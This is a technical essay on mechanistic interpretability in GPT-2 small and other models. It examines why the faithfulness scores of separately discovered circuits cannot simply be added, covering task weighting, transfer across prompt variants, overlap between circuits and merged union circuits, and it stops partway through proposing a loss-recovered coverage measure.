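This can mislead a search for circuits, as Chen and colleagues show. They divide a gate's effect equally among its edges, which matches the Shapley value when the edges are interchangeable. If a two-edge AND gate contributes 0.8, each edge gets 0.4, even though removing either one loses the full 0.8. Chen and colleagues suggest this is why Edge Pruning, which selects edges by their individual effects, keeps relatively few AND edges.

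A part's value also depends on which other parts we count. If we count a third redundant head, the value of each falls from 50% to 33%, although the first two haven't changed. An exact calculation for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would require about 2 × 10⁴³ ablations, so researchers would have to estimate the values from a sample or divide the model into far fewer parts.

Reporting the interaction alongside the credits would solve part of the problem, since it is −100 for the redundant parts, +100 for the dependent parts and 0 for the independent ones. But calculating it requires F(A ∪ B), which is the joint score we get by running the model with both parts in place, so there is no longer any need to add.

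## How much of the model's behaviour does one circuit's score speak for?

A circuit's faithfulness score applies only to the kind of prompts researchers tested it on. Even a joint score for all 26 heads in the IOI circuit, with every interaction included, would be an average over sentences in which two people are together and one gives the other something. To turn such scores into a share of GPT-2 small's behaviour, we would also need to know how often each kind of prompt occurs in ordinary text.

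### An average over chosen prompts

Wang and colleagues used 15 templates for IOI, and Hanna and colleagues used one for greater-than. A recipe like this defines a probability distribution D over prompts, because it fixes which sentences can occur and how often. If s(x) is the circuit's score on prompt x, its score for the task is the expectation

S = E[ s(x) ], with x drawn from D.

A different set of prompts can give a different faithfulness score for the same circuit. Even the intact model's average logit difference on IOI prompts is 3.56 in Wang and colleagues' study and 4.11 in Conmy and colleagues', because the prompts differ.

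Ordinary text mixes many kinds of prediction. Suppose task t makes up a share wₜ of all the predictions that the model has to make, and its circuit has the score Sₜ. The average over all text is then

w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w₀S₀,

where w₀ is the share of predictions that belong to no task with a known circuit. The weights add up to 1, so scores from different distributions combine as a weighted average. If we want the total to mean "share accounted for", we have to set S₀ to 0.

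Here is an example with invented weights and the two best-known scores.

| Task | Share of predictions (invented) | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.01% | 87% | 0.0087% |
| Greater-than | 0.001% | 89.5% | 0.0009% |
| Both | 0.011% | 87.2% | 0.0096% |

Together the two circuits account for less than 0.01% of the model's predictions. Reaching 1% would take circuits for about 115 non-overlapping tasks, each as common as IOI is here. Raising the greater-than score to 100% would add about 0.0001 percentage points, while a circuit for one more task like IOI would add more than 80 times as much. The total therefore depends far more on how common the tasks are than on whether a circuit scores 80% or 95%.

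The example ignores that the two scores are in different units. Also, the 87% is a ratio of two averages. When prompts from several tasks are pooled, a score of this kind weights each task by its frequency multiplied by the full model's average on it. GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 1.6 times as large on the capital and country task as on IOI, so if the two tasks were equally common, the capital and country task would count 1.6 times as much.

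### Why the weights are unknown

A task has no agreed boundary. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that circuit researchers study tasks that people have named but not formally specified, and use a dataset in place of a definition. It is unclear, for example, whether IOI includes sentences with three people, or with "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. A broader definition gives the task a larger weight, but the published score covers only the forms that the researchers tested. If IOI in a broad sense made up 0.01% of predictions and the 15 templates represented a tenth of those, the 87% score would apply to only 0.001% of predictions. The contribution from the other nine tenths would depend on scores that nobody had measured.

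Tasks also overlap. Suppose a story contains "John gave a drink to Mary" and later reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model can predict "Mary" by identifying the indirect object or by copying the earlier phrase. This prediction belongs to both tasks, so adding their weights counts it twice. The correct weight for the pair is w₁ + w₂ − w₁₂, where w₁₂ is the share of predictions that belong to both. It is unclear which circuit's score should apply to that share.

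Most of GPT-2 small's predictions don't belong to any named task. The model predicts a next token after every token it reads. The prompt "While Mary and John were working at the store, John gave a drink to" has about 15 tokens, and the IOI score covers only the prediction after the last token. Even in a text made up entirely of such sentences, IOI would account for about one prediction in 15. Testing circuits directly on general text would avoid the need to weight the task scores, but the published scores come from task prompts.

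### Repeating the other name

Small changes to a prompt greatly affect the IOI circuit's score, so we can't assume the score holds even for similar sentences.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the published circuit in GPT-2 small on the original prompt format and on two variants that repeat the indirect object as well as the subject, with 200 prompts for each. The circuit scores 89.5% on the original format and 128.5% and 258.6% on the variants, even though the simple algorithm of removing the repeated name should fail on the variants because both names are repeated.

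These high scores are an artefact of the ablation. The intact model can detect that both names are repeated, which reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one. The circuit includes the duplicate token heads only at the second mention of the subject, so the test ablates them elsewhere and removes much of the evidence that the right name is repeated too. The right name's lead is then larger in the circuit than in the full model.

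When the researchers searched for new circuits on the variants, they found all 26 original heads, along with 10 or 20 additional edges. The mechanism seems to carry over almost intact, although the score nearly triples. An even mix of the three formats would average 159%, which is meaningless as a share of behaviour.

### Circuits from one variant tested on another

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* is broader, covering four tasks in 32 variants. It uses 600 prompts to find each variant's circuit and 200 to test it. Each circuit keeps 5% of the model's edges, and its score is normalised faithfulness based on the logit difference. The main method for choosing edges is EAP-IG, which estimates their importance from gradients instead of removing them one at a time.

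The table shows some of the results for IOI in GPT-2 small. "Mixed" prompts combine the ABBA and BABA name orders, and "letters" prompts use "Person X" and "Person Y".

| Circuit found on | Tested on ABBA | BABA | Mixed | Letters | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Mixed | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
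| Letters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Three people | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The circuit found on mixed prompts scores from 0.40 to 0.76, depending on which IOI prompts we test it on. The circuit found on a given variant also isn't necessarily the one that scores highest on it. On prompts with three people, the BABA circuit scores 0.68, while the circuit found on those prompts scores 0.56.

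A score can easily give some prompts more weight than others without the reader noticing, as the "mixed" column shows. The BABA circuit scores 0.55 on ABBA prompts and 0.85 on BABA prompts, so an even mix should give about 0.70. But its score on mixed prompts is 0.85, which suggests that either the test set is mostly BABA prompts or BABA prompts have much larger gaps between their clean and corrupted scores.

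The researchers tested whether a circuit transfers to another variant by comparing its score there with the score of the circuit found on that variant. They counted a failure if the transferred circuit scored lower by more than the test set's sampling noise. They made 136 comparisons between pairs of variants, using GPT-2 small and two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

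| Model | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26 | 37 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14 | 43 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

GPT-2 small's three successes all come from the task of completing repeated sequences. None of its seven IOI pairs transferred in both directions. The pair that failed in both directions was names against letters. For this pair, we can compare the circuits found by EAP-IG, by EAP, which is a cruder gradient method, and by E-Act, which ablates each edge directly.

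| Method | Name prompts: own circuit | Name prompts: letter circuit | Letter prompts: own circuit | Letter prompts: name circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| E-Act | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| EAP | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

With both EAP-IG and E-Act, each circuit loses a substantial part of its advantage when tested on the other variant. With EAP, the letter circuit does better on name prompts than the name circuit does.

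The negative scores for GPT-2 small's IOI circuits, down to −0.85, also come from EAP. Six of the seven IOI circuits EAP found score below 0.3 on the prompts used to find them. The paper warns against treating differences between such circuits as evidence about mechanisms, since the circuits don't explain their own data. But because scores can be negative, untested prompts could lower a total.

Difficulty may explain some of the other drops. GPT-2 small prefers the right name on over 98% of ordinary IOI prompts in either order, but on only 60.8% of prompts with three people. It is right on 99.8% of the letter prompts, so difficulty is unlikely to explain that failure.

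### One mechanism behind many circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives strong reason not to assume that each failed transfer reveals another mechanism, and so another task to explain. It studies a task in which the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, then has to predict the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. They ran the ACDC search three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

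In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different bands share on average 37% of their combined edges, and two from the same band share only 39%. Most of the variation between circuits therefore comes from the search itself.

To test whether the differences matter, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition the added edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own condition. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the edges found in all five lacked.

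Whole circuits could still transfer poorly. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits found on common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper's explanation is that the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. A 20-point shortfall can therefore arise without a second mechanism. Differences in circuit size may also explain many of the 86 one-way transfers in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, which treats only the seven two-way failures as its strongest evidence of distinct mechanisms.

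A low transfer score can still point to a real difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a test of this on small transformers trained on two rules, copying from the prompt and answering from a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different parts. In those six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average relative gain of −6%.

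The names-and-letters pair in GPT-2 small falls somewhere in between. With E-Act, each variant's circuit scores about 69% as high on the other variant as that variant's own circuit does. This is far from a collapse, though the Pythia study measures transfer differently. That study also changed word frequency rather than wording, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 small uses the same mechanism for names and letters.

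A single circuit for a task can also hide real differences between prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate IOI circuit for every prompt, including the signals that determine where each head attends. In GPT-2 small, these circuits split cleanly by name order and show no clear grouping by the 15 wordings, whereas in Pythia-160M they group by wording.

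Name mover head 9.9 takes part in both of GPT-2 small's groups but receives different signals in each. When the right name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair. When it comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. But the difference in the signals does not depend on the descriptions, and a list of heads would not show it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did not test for specialisation at this level of detail, so its results don't rule out such specialisation.

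### What a count of tasks would count

If we can't weight the tasks, counting circuits won't tell us how many tasks researchers have explained, because one task can have several circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for two IOI circuits while penalising any overlap. They found one with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, with only 96 edges in common. When all other edges are set to zero, each circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. Since both circuits perform the same task, we can count its weight only once in the total. Because the search favoured circuits that differ, the result shows that both sets of edges can do the task, but not that the full model normally relies on both.

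Conversely, one circuit can contain the mechanisms for two different tasks without its score showing this. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, a GPT-2 small circuit found on an even mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts scores 0.63 on each task. Circuits with the same number of edges, each found on one task alone, get similar scores on their own tasks (0.63 for IOI and 0.60 for sequence completion). But the sequence-completion circuit scores −0.47 on IOI, so the two tasks seem to need different mechanisms.

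The model's parts don't provide a natural unit for counting either. Li and Subramani found that, in larger models, circuits for two different tasks found by the same search method shared on average 56% of their combined heads and MLP layers. Circuits for the same task found by two different methods shared only 23%. When they compared circuits made of individual MLP neurons, ablating a task's own circuit did much more damage than ablating another task's. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. Counting by heads and MLP layers would therefore merge most of the tasks, while counting by neurons would split each task into almost as many pieces as there are prompts.

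The weighted average does not depend on how we divide the model's behaviour into tasks, as long as each task's score averages over its types of prompt in the proportions in which they occur in real text. If we split IOI into ABBA and BABA prompts, one task becomes two, but their weights add up to the old weight and their weighted scores add up to the old contribution, which is still 0.0087% in the invented example. The published scores may not meet this condition, because they average over templates that researchers wrote.

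## What happens when circuits share parts or are merged?

Instead of adding scores, we could count components. Circuits for different tasks are lists of parts from the same model, so we can combine them without converting between metrics or weighting tasks by how common they are. The resulting union circuit contains every component or edge that belongs to at least one of the circuits. We can count its members exactly, but the count doesn't measure how much of the model the circuits explain. A union circuit also sometimes does worse on a task than one of the circuits it contains.

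### Heads on both lists

These are the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, numbered by layer and head.

| Class | Heads |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 |

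The greater-than circuit has seven heads, among them 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 belong to both circuits. Adding 26 and 7 gives 33 heads, but this counts 5.5 and 6.9 twice, and the union contains only 31. For any two circuits A and B,

|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|,

where the bars stand for the number of components and A ∩ B contains the components that both circuits share. The overlap grows if we include MLP layers. The IOI test left all 12 running and the greater-than circuit contains four, so the lists have 38 and 11 components, with six in common. The sum is 49, but the union has 43.

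Removing duplicates corrects the head count to 31, but that count still doesn't measure what we understand. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the final "17" matches the start of "1732", so the heads attend to "32", the number that the later MLP layers use. In an IOI prompt, the second "John" matches the first, so the heads attend to the word after the first "John". The IOI circuit doesn't use that word, but it does use the match as a sign that the name has occurred before.

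So we can describe these heads as doing one job, matching repeated tokens, and then a single explanation covers both tasks. We can also describe them as doing two jobs, fetching a number for greater-than and reporting a repeated name for IOI, and then explaining their part in IOI doesn't explain their part in greater-than. The union has 31 heads under either description.

### The same heads in a different task

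Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, give the best evidence that the same head can do the same job in two tasks. They compared IOI with a task about coloured objects. The prompt lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does badly on this task, so they used GPT-2 medium, where they first found a close counterpart of the IOI circuit. GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three colours, but is right only 49.6% of the time.

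Each circuit was found by tracing effects backwards from the output and keeping the most important 2% of heads at each stage. The two circuits together contain 32 heads, and 25 of these (78%) belong to both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head belong only to the IOI circuit. Three others, which pass the mover heads information about which object the question is about, belong only to the coloured-objects circuit. The IOI circuit therefore has 29 heads and the coloured-objects circuit has 28. These add up to 57, almost twice the number of heads in the union.

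A shared head might still do unrelated things in the two tasks, so Merullo and colleagues also intervened on the model. In IOI, the inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name. On coloured objects, these heads are active but spread their attention over all the colours, which doesn't help. When the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Altering only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

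This is good evidence that the inhibition and mover heads form a mechanism that works in both tasks. It also shows that a list of heads gives little information. The inhibition heads were active during the coloured-objects task and could almost have solved it with the right input, but that task's circuit excludes them because their actual effect was slightly harmful.

Merullo and colleagues warn that they can't measure overlap exactly, because there is no well-defined criterion for whether a component belongs to a circuit. A cutoff other than 2% could change both the 25 and the 32. They also found that, of the ten most important heads for each task, the tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet several of the XL heads that mattered for IOI behaved the same way on coloured objects, so an overlap of zero doesn't rule out a similar mechanism.

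Overlap with less similar tasks was lower. In GPT-2 medium, only three of the 18 components for greater-than were also in the IOI circuit, and Merullo and colleagues attribute this overlap to ordinary induction. They add that in GPT-2 small the two circuits have essentially no heads or behaviours in common. This is slightly too strong for heads, since both circuits include heads 5.5 and 6.9, but it fairly describes the two algorithms.

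A third comparison shows that it can be hard to tell whether shared heads do one job or two. For prompts like "The capital of France is", GPT-2 medium uses seven mover heads, four of which it also uses for IOI and coloured objects. In those two tasks the heads copy a name or a colour from the prompt, but in the capital task they attend to "France" and promote "Paris", which isn't in the prompt. The heads may still be doing the same thing, moving whatever information they find at a position. Earlier MLP layers build up the information at the country's position, so the difference between the tasks could lie mostly in those layers.

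### How the size of a union depends on the unit

Circuits that overlap in their components may overlap much less in their edges, and hardly at all in their weights, the individual numbers that a component multiplies its inputs by. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) extracted GPT-2 small circuits for several kinds of grammatical agreement, selecting both edges and weights. Reflexive pronouns must agree with their subject in gender and number ("Many girls insulted themselves"), and determiners with their noun ("this sketch", not "this sketches"). The table gives the overlap between pairs of circuits as the intersection divided by the union (the Jaccard index).

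| Tasks | Edge overlap | Weight overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender and pronoun number | 18.3% | 0.9% |
| Pronoun gender and determiner | 14.9% | 2.7% |
| Pronoun number and determiner | 16.2% | 1.1% |
| Determiner with regular and irregular nouns | 21.1% | 4.7% |

The two pronoun tasks overlap more in edges than either does with the determiner task, but less in weights. Yu and colleagues suggest that edges direct a task and weights store the information it needs, so similar tasks may use many of the same edges but different information. Adding the sizes of two circuits gives nearly the right total if we count weights, but a noticeably high one if we count edges.

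A union of circuits can also grow without covering any new task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues repeated their search for IOI circuits in GPT-2 until they had 20. These had 929 edges on average and gave the right name on 99.6% of prompts. Their sizes add up to about 18,600 edges, but their union has 7,382, or 23% of the model's edges, and only 11 edges belong to all 20. The search penalised overlap, but the union still had 6,560 edges when the researchers dropped the penalty and varied only the random starting point. Because all 20 circuits perform the same task, a union containing a fifth of the model's edges does not mean that researchers have explained a fifth of the model.

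Chen and colleagues also found an IOI circuit with just three edges. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, the circuit gave the right name on 86.7% of prompts. This is surprising because 10.7 is a negative name mover, which works against the right answer in the published circuit. A likely reason is that the head lowers the logit of every name it attends to. Without its usual query and key inputs, it would attend equally to all positions and so lower "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary". The same head can therefore help or hurt depending on what else is running, and we can't predict which from its presence in a union.

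### Running one task's circuit on another task

If two tasks use the same mechanism, the circuit for one should also work on the other. Hanna and colleagues used this idea in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* to test what overlap between circuits means in GPT-2 small. They took a circuit with at least 85% faithfulness for each of their six tasks, and added three closely related tasks so that some pairs should match. Two are versions of greater-than, one with prices and one with number sequences, and the third is to name a country's capital instead of a capital's country. They then ran every circuit on every task and divided each result by that of the task's own circuit.

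Every pair of circuits has an overlap of at least 0.25 in heads and MLP layers, and usually between 0.05 and 0.15 in edges. Yet most circuits have near-zero faithfulness on other tasks, so unrelated tasks can share many components without sharing a mechanism that works for both. The circuits for the greater-than variants have component overlaps of 0.6 or more and work well on one another's tasks.

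Across all pairs, overlap correlates strongly with cross-task faithfulness, at 0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges. Much of this correlation comes from pairs with very high or very low overlap, and overlap predicts faithfulness poorly in between. For example, the circuits for hypernymy ("diamonds, and other" gives "gems") and for the capital and country task have a component overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital and country task, but the capital and country circuit reaches only 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference.

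Hanna and colleagues think the hypernymy circuit does better partly because it is much larger, so they tried a one-sided measure, the share of one circuit's components that the other contains. This measure reflected the hypernymy circuit's wide reach, but it also made unrelated pairs, such as hypernymy and greater-than, look more similar than they are.

A circuit that includes nearly all the right components may still be unfaithful. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that included at least 90% of the components in the circuit found by hand. Its faithfulness was 0%, and the equivalent greater-than circuit reached 51%. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits probably fail because they lack the edge from the input to the first MLP layer. Omitting one edge out of hundreds hardly changes the overlap but can make the circuit fail.

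The hypernymy circuit scores 0.61 on the capital and country task, so it already does much of what the capital and country circuit does there. If we add both circuits' scores, we count some of this performance twice. We can't correct the sum by subtracting 0.61, because that number depends on which circuit we run on which task. When we run the capital and country circuit on the hypernymy task, it scores 0.2.

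### Components that almost every task needs

A component can also appear in two circuits because the model can do very little without it. Li and Subramani tested for this in their five larger models, with six tasks that included addition, IOI and science questions. They compared the drop in accuracy on a task when they ablated its own circuit with the average drop when they ablated the other five circuits:

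specificity gap = drop from the task's own circuit − average drop from other tasks' circuits.

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, while removing one of the other circuits lowers it by 20 points on average. The 40-point gap shows that the addition circuit matters more for addition than the others do. A gap near zero would mean that removing any of the six circuits lowers accuracy by about the same amount.

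| Unit | Method for choosing the circuit | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 points |

RelP, like EAP-IG, estimates how much each unit matters without ablating the units one at a time. The gap of 0.7 corresponds to the average overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits. Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlap, except those for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark, but neuron circuits also vary greatly from prompt to prompt. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI didn't change accuracy.

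The shared components seem to be mostly general-purpose. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP layers and three are attention heads. One of these heads attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Li and Subramani also compared the part that two circuits share with the part that belongs to only one of them. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Only addition had a clearly task-specific part, and removing it reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

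Li and Subramani use these results to question earlier work, including the coloured-objects study, that treats shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. The criticism applies only partly to that study. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so general-purpose MLP layers didn't raise their overlap figure of 78%, and their intervention tested what some of the heads do. But the criticism holds for overlap figures reported without such a test.

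These results need not conflict with those for GPT-2 small, where most circuits fail on other tasks. Hanna and colleagues tested whether a circuit is enough for another task, whereas Li and Subramani tested whether the model can do another task without the circuit. The shared parts could easily be necessary for both tasks and sufficient for neither. In that case, a union of the circuits would correctly count each shared part once, but we would learn little about any particular task from most of the parts in the union.

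### Merging circuits for string operations

*Circuit Compositions* contains a direct test of unions. The researchers trained a 58-million-parameter transformer with separate parts for reading the input and writing the output, unlike GPT-2. It learned ten operations on strings of symbols. Five of them turn A B C D into the following:

| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
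| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

A sixth, copy, leaves the string unchanged. For each operation, the researchers looked for a small set of activations that reproduces the model's output when they hold all the others at their average. They then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belongs to either one, and measured how often the merged circuit gives exactly the right output.

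| Test task | Circuits on their own | Union |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Neither repeat nor reverse can do it | 78% |
| Copy | Repeat 90%, reverse 0% | 80% |
| Reverse | Swap 27%, reverse 96% | 45% |

The echo result is the most encouraging because neither circuit can do the task alone, but together they usually succeed. The union of swap and reverse also reached 33% on shift, better than either circuit alone.

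On tasks that one of the circuits can already do, merging lowered accuracy. The union of swap and reverse contains every activation in the reverse circuit, yet its accuracy on reversing is less than half as high. Adding the separate accuracies would predict 123%, taking the better one would predict 96%, and averaging them would predict about 62%. All three are well above the 45% that the researchers measured. (Swapping and reversing give the same result for strings of two or three symbols, which may be why the swap circuit gets 27% on a task it isn't meant for.)

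### Why a union can do worse than its better member

Merging restores components that were excluded from the better circuit. These may push towards a wrong answer, and whatever normally offsets them may be in neither circuit. In the following invented example, a positive total means the model gets the answer right. Component c is in the swap circuit, and component d is in neither.

| | Reverse circuit | Union | Full model |
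|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the reverse circuit | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Component c | 0 (ablated) | −4 | −4 |
| Component d | 0 (ablated) | 0 (ablated) | +4 |
| Total | +3 | −1 | +3 |

The reverse circuit matches the full model exactly, but the union gives the wrong answer because it includes c without d. The contributions in this example are additive, so a union can fail even when the parts don't interact.

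The replacement values are another possible cause. When the researchers tested a circuit for one operation, they held the excluded activations at their averages over prompts for that operation. A union of two circuits has two possible sets of averages, and they used the first circuit's. The union of swap and reverse therefore differs from the union of reverse and swap, even though both keep the same activations.

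Each prompt names the operation the model should perform, so average activations over swap prompts can still encode the instruction to swap. If the swap circuit comes first, the excluded activations may still signal "swap" when the prompt's instruction is to reverse. The experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of the added components. The researchers suggest that the union moves the first circuit's activations towards those of the second, which allows new abilities such as echo but weakens existing ones.

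Anyone who merged the IOI and greater-than circuits would face the same choice of replacement values, because those used in each test don't make sense for the other task's prompts. The list of 31 heads therefore doesn't fully specify how to test the merged circuit.

Zero ablation avoids the choice, because the replacement value is zero for every task. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, search for GPT-2 circuits that still work when everything else is set to zero. Their IOI circuit chooses the right name on every test prompt with 2% of the model's edges and 1.8% of its weights. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *CircuitTree*, report that Yu and colleagues also merged two GPT-2 circuits for different tasks by taking their union, which largely kept the performance of both, but they give no figures. If both circuits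 were as small as the IOI one, their union would contain at most about 4% of the edges, so it could hardly have succeeded by restoring most of the model. This is the most direct evidence that separately discovered circuits in GPT-2 can still work when merged.

### Merging 39 circuits from a speech model

Wei and colleagues merged far more circuits, but in HuBERT, a different kind of model that turns recorded speech into internal representations. They had 39 circuits, one for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants of English, and each circuit decides whether a syllable contains its sound. Plain unions of two vowel circuits did clearly worse than the same two circuits run separately. The researchers identified two causes and corrected for each.

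One cause is that circuits differ in density. Some keep 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so denser circuits dominate the union. Wei and colleagues multiply each circuit's part of a matrix by t/d, where d is the circuit's density in that matrix and t is the geometric mean of all the circuits' densities. With densities of 2% and 18%, t is √(2 × 18) = 6%, so the sparse circuit's part is multiplied by 3 and the dense circuit's by 1/3.

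The other cause is interference, where a weight or edge that one circuit needs harms another. To limit this, the method works one matrix at a time and merges the circuits' versions of a matrix only if every circuit's F1 score, which combines missed sounds and false alarms, stays within 0.02 of its score without merging. The method merges circuits in pairs, then fours, and so on, and it keeps the sharing that worked at earlier stages even if a later merge fails.

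| Vowel system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 separate circuits | 82.3% |
| Merged one circuit at a time | 77.9% |
| Merged in pairs, then fours, and so on | 81.8% |
| Whole HuBERT model | 86.4% |

Wei and colleagues then combined the merged vowel and consonant circuits to transcribe whole syllables, using another circuit to determine whether the vowel or the consonant comes first. The system got 64.8% of syllables right, compared with 66.0% when the 39 circuits shared nothing. No single circuit could do this task, and the merging procedure did not optimise for it. The small loss of 1.2 points shows that circuits can be compatible even when a plain union of them fails, because a better way of merging can recover almost all of the accuracy that the union loses.

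The ceiling of 66.0% is the accuracy of the unmerged circuits, not of the whole model, so we can't use 64.8 out of 66.0 to work out what share of HuBERT's ability the circuits capture. For vowels, where the whole model's accuracy is available, the separate circuits score 4.1 points below it before any merging.

The merged system is also not a single union circuit in the usual sense, because for most matrices it uses different versions depending on which sound it is checking. Almost all matrices (99.5%) have a version that at least some sounds share, but only 30.3% have one that all the sounds in a group share. The method rejects merges that reduce accuracy too much, so high accuracy is expected, and the amount of sharing is more informative. The scaling also changes the strength of the weights, so the merged system no longer consists only of parts of HuBERT as they normally operate. This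 is no problem if the aim is a compact transcriber, but it matters if the aim is to describe what the original model does.

### Does a working union measure coverage?

Testing a union circuit on several tasks measures all the parts running together, which a sum of separate scores cannot do. If someone ran the 31 heads of the IOI and greater-than circuits as one circuit and recovered most of the full model's performance on both tasks, we would know that neither circuit interferes with the other. We would also have a single reduced model of known size.

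But this result would apply only to IOI and greater-than prompts. The union might do badly on all other sentences, as most of the GPT-2 small circuits do outside their own tasks. If it did well on them, the reason could be its size. The circuit for the string operation that puts the second of two strings first keeps 39% of the model's activations, so a union of several circuits that size might contain most of the model. A union that contains the whole model is perfectly faithful on all tasks, even if nobody understands any part of it.

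A merged circuit can therefore perform well on a task even when we can't explain how. The union of repeat and reverse gets 78% on echo, so it covers most of that task by a purely behavioural measure. But even if we fully understood how the model repeats a string and how it reverses one, we wouldn't know how the merged circuit produces A B C D D without studying the union itself.

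## What would a valid measure of joint coverage need, and does one exist?

A valid measure of joint coverage would run all the explained parts of a model at the same time, on ordinary text, and score the result once. No existing measure does this for the published circuits in GPT-2 small, though several come close in some respects. They also share the harder problem that switching parts off can show which parts a model needs, but not whether anyone understands them.

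### Seven requirements

1. All circuits should face the same sample of general text. Every kind of prediction then counts as often as it occurs, and nobody has to decide where one task ends and another begins.
2. One metric should compare the whole output. A logit difference won't do, because most text offers no obvious wrong answer to compare with the right one.
3. One ablation and one reference distribution should apply throughout. Otherwise the ablated parts keep supplying different information for each circuit.
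4. The scale needs a common zero and a common ceiling, so that a percentage point is always the same amount.
5. A part that belongs to several circuits should count once.
6. All the circuits should run together, because interactions and interference between them appear only then.
7. A larger explanation should pay for its size. Without such a charge, the best explanation would be to keep the whole model.

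### A candidate measure

The usual measure of how well a language model predicts text is the cross-entropy loss. For each token in a text, we take the probability p that the model gave to that token before seeing it, and average −ln p over all tokens. A lower loss is better. To measure coverage, we could calculate how much of the model's loss the union circuit recovers:

1. Merge all the circuits into one union circuit U, listed as edges.
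2. Draw two samples of general text, one for testing and one as the reference distribution.
3. Run the model on the test sample. Edges in U work normally, and every other edge carries its average activation over the reference sample.
4. Repeat the run with no edges kept, with all edges kept, and with random sets of edges of the same size as U.

If L(U) is the loss with only U kept, L(∅) the loss with nothing kept and L(M) the loss of the full model, then

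loss recovered = [ L(∅) − L(U) ] / [ L(∅) − L(M) ].

Here is an example with invented numbers for two circuits.

| Edges kept | Share of all edges | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.5 | 0% |
| Circuit A | 6% | 7.5 | 20% |
| Circuit B | 8% | 7.0 | 30% |
| A and B together | 11% | 6.5 | 40% |
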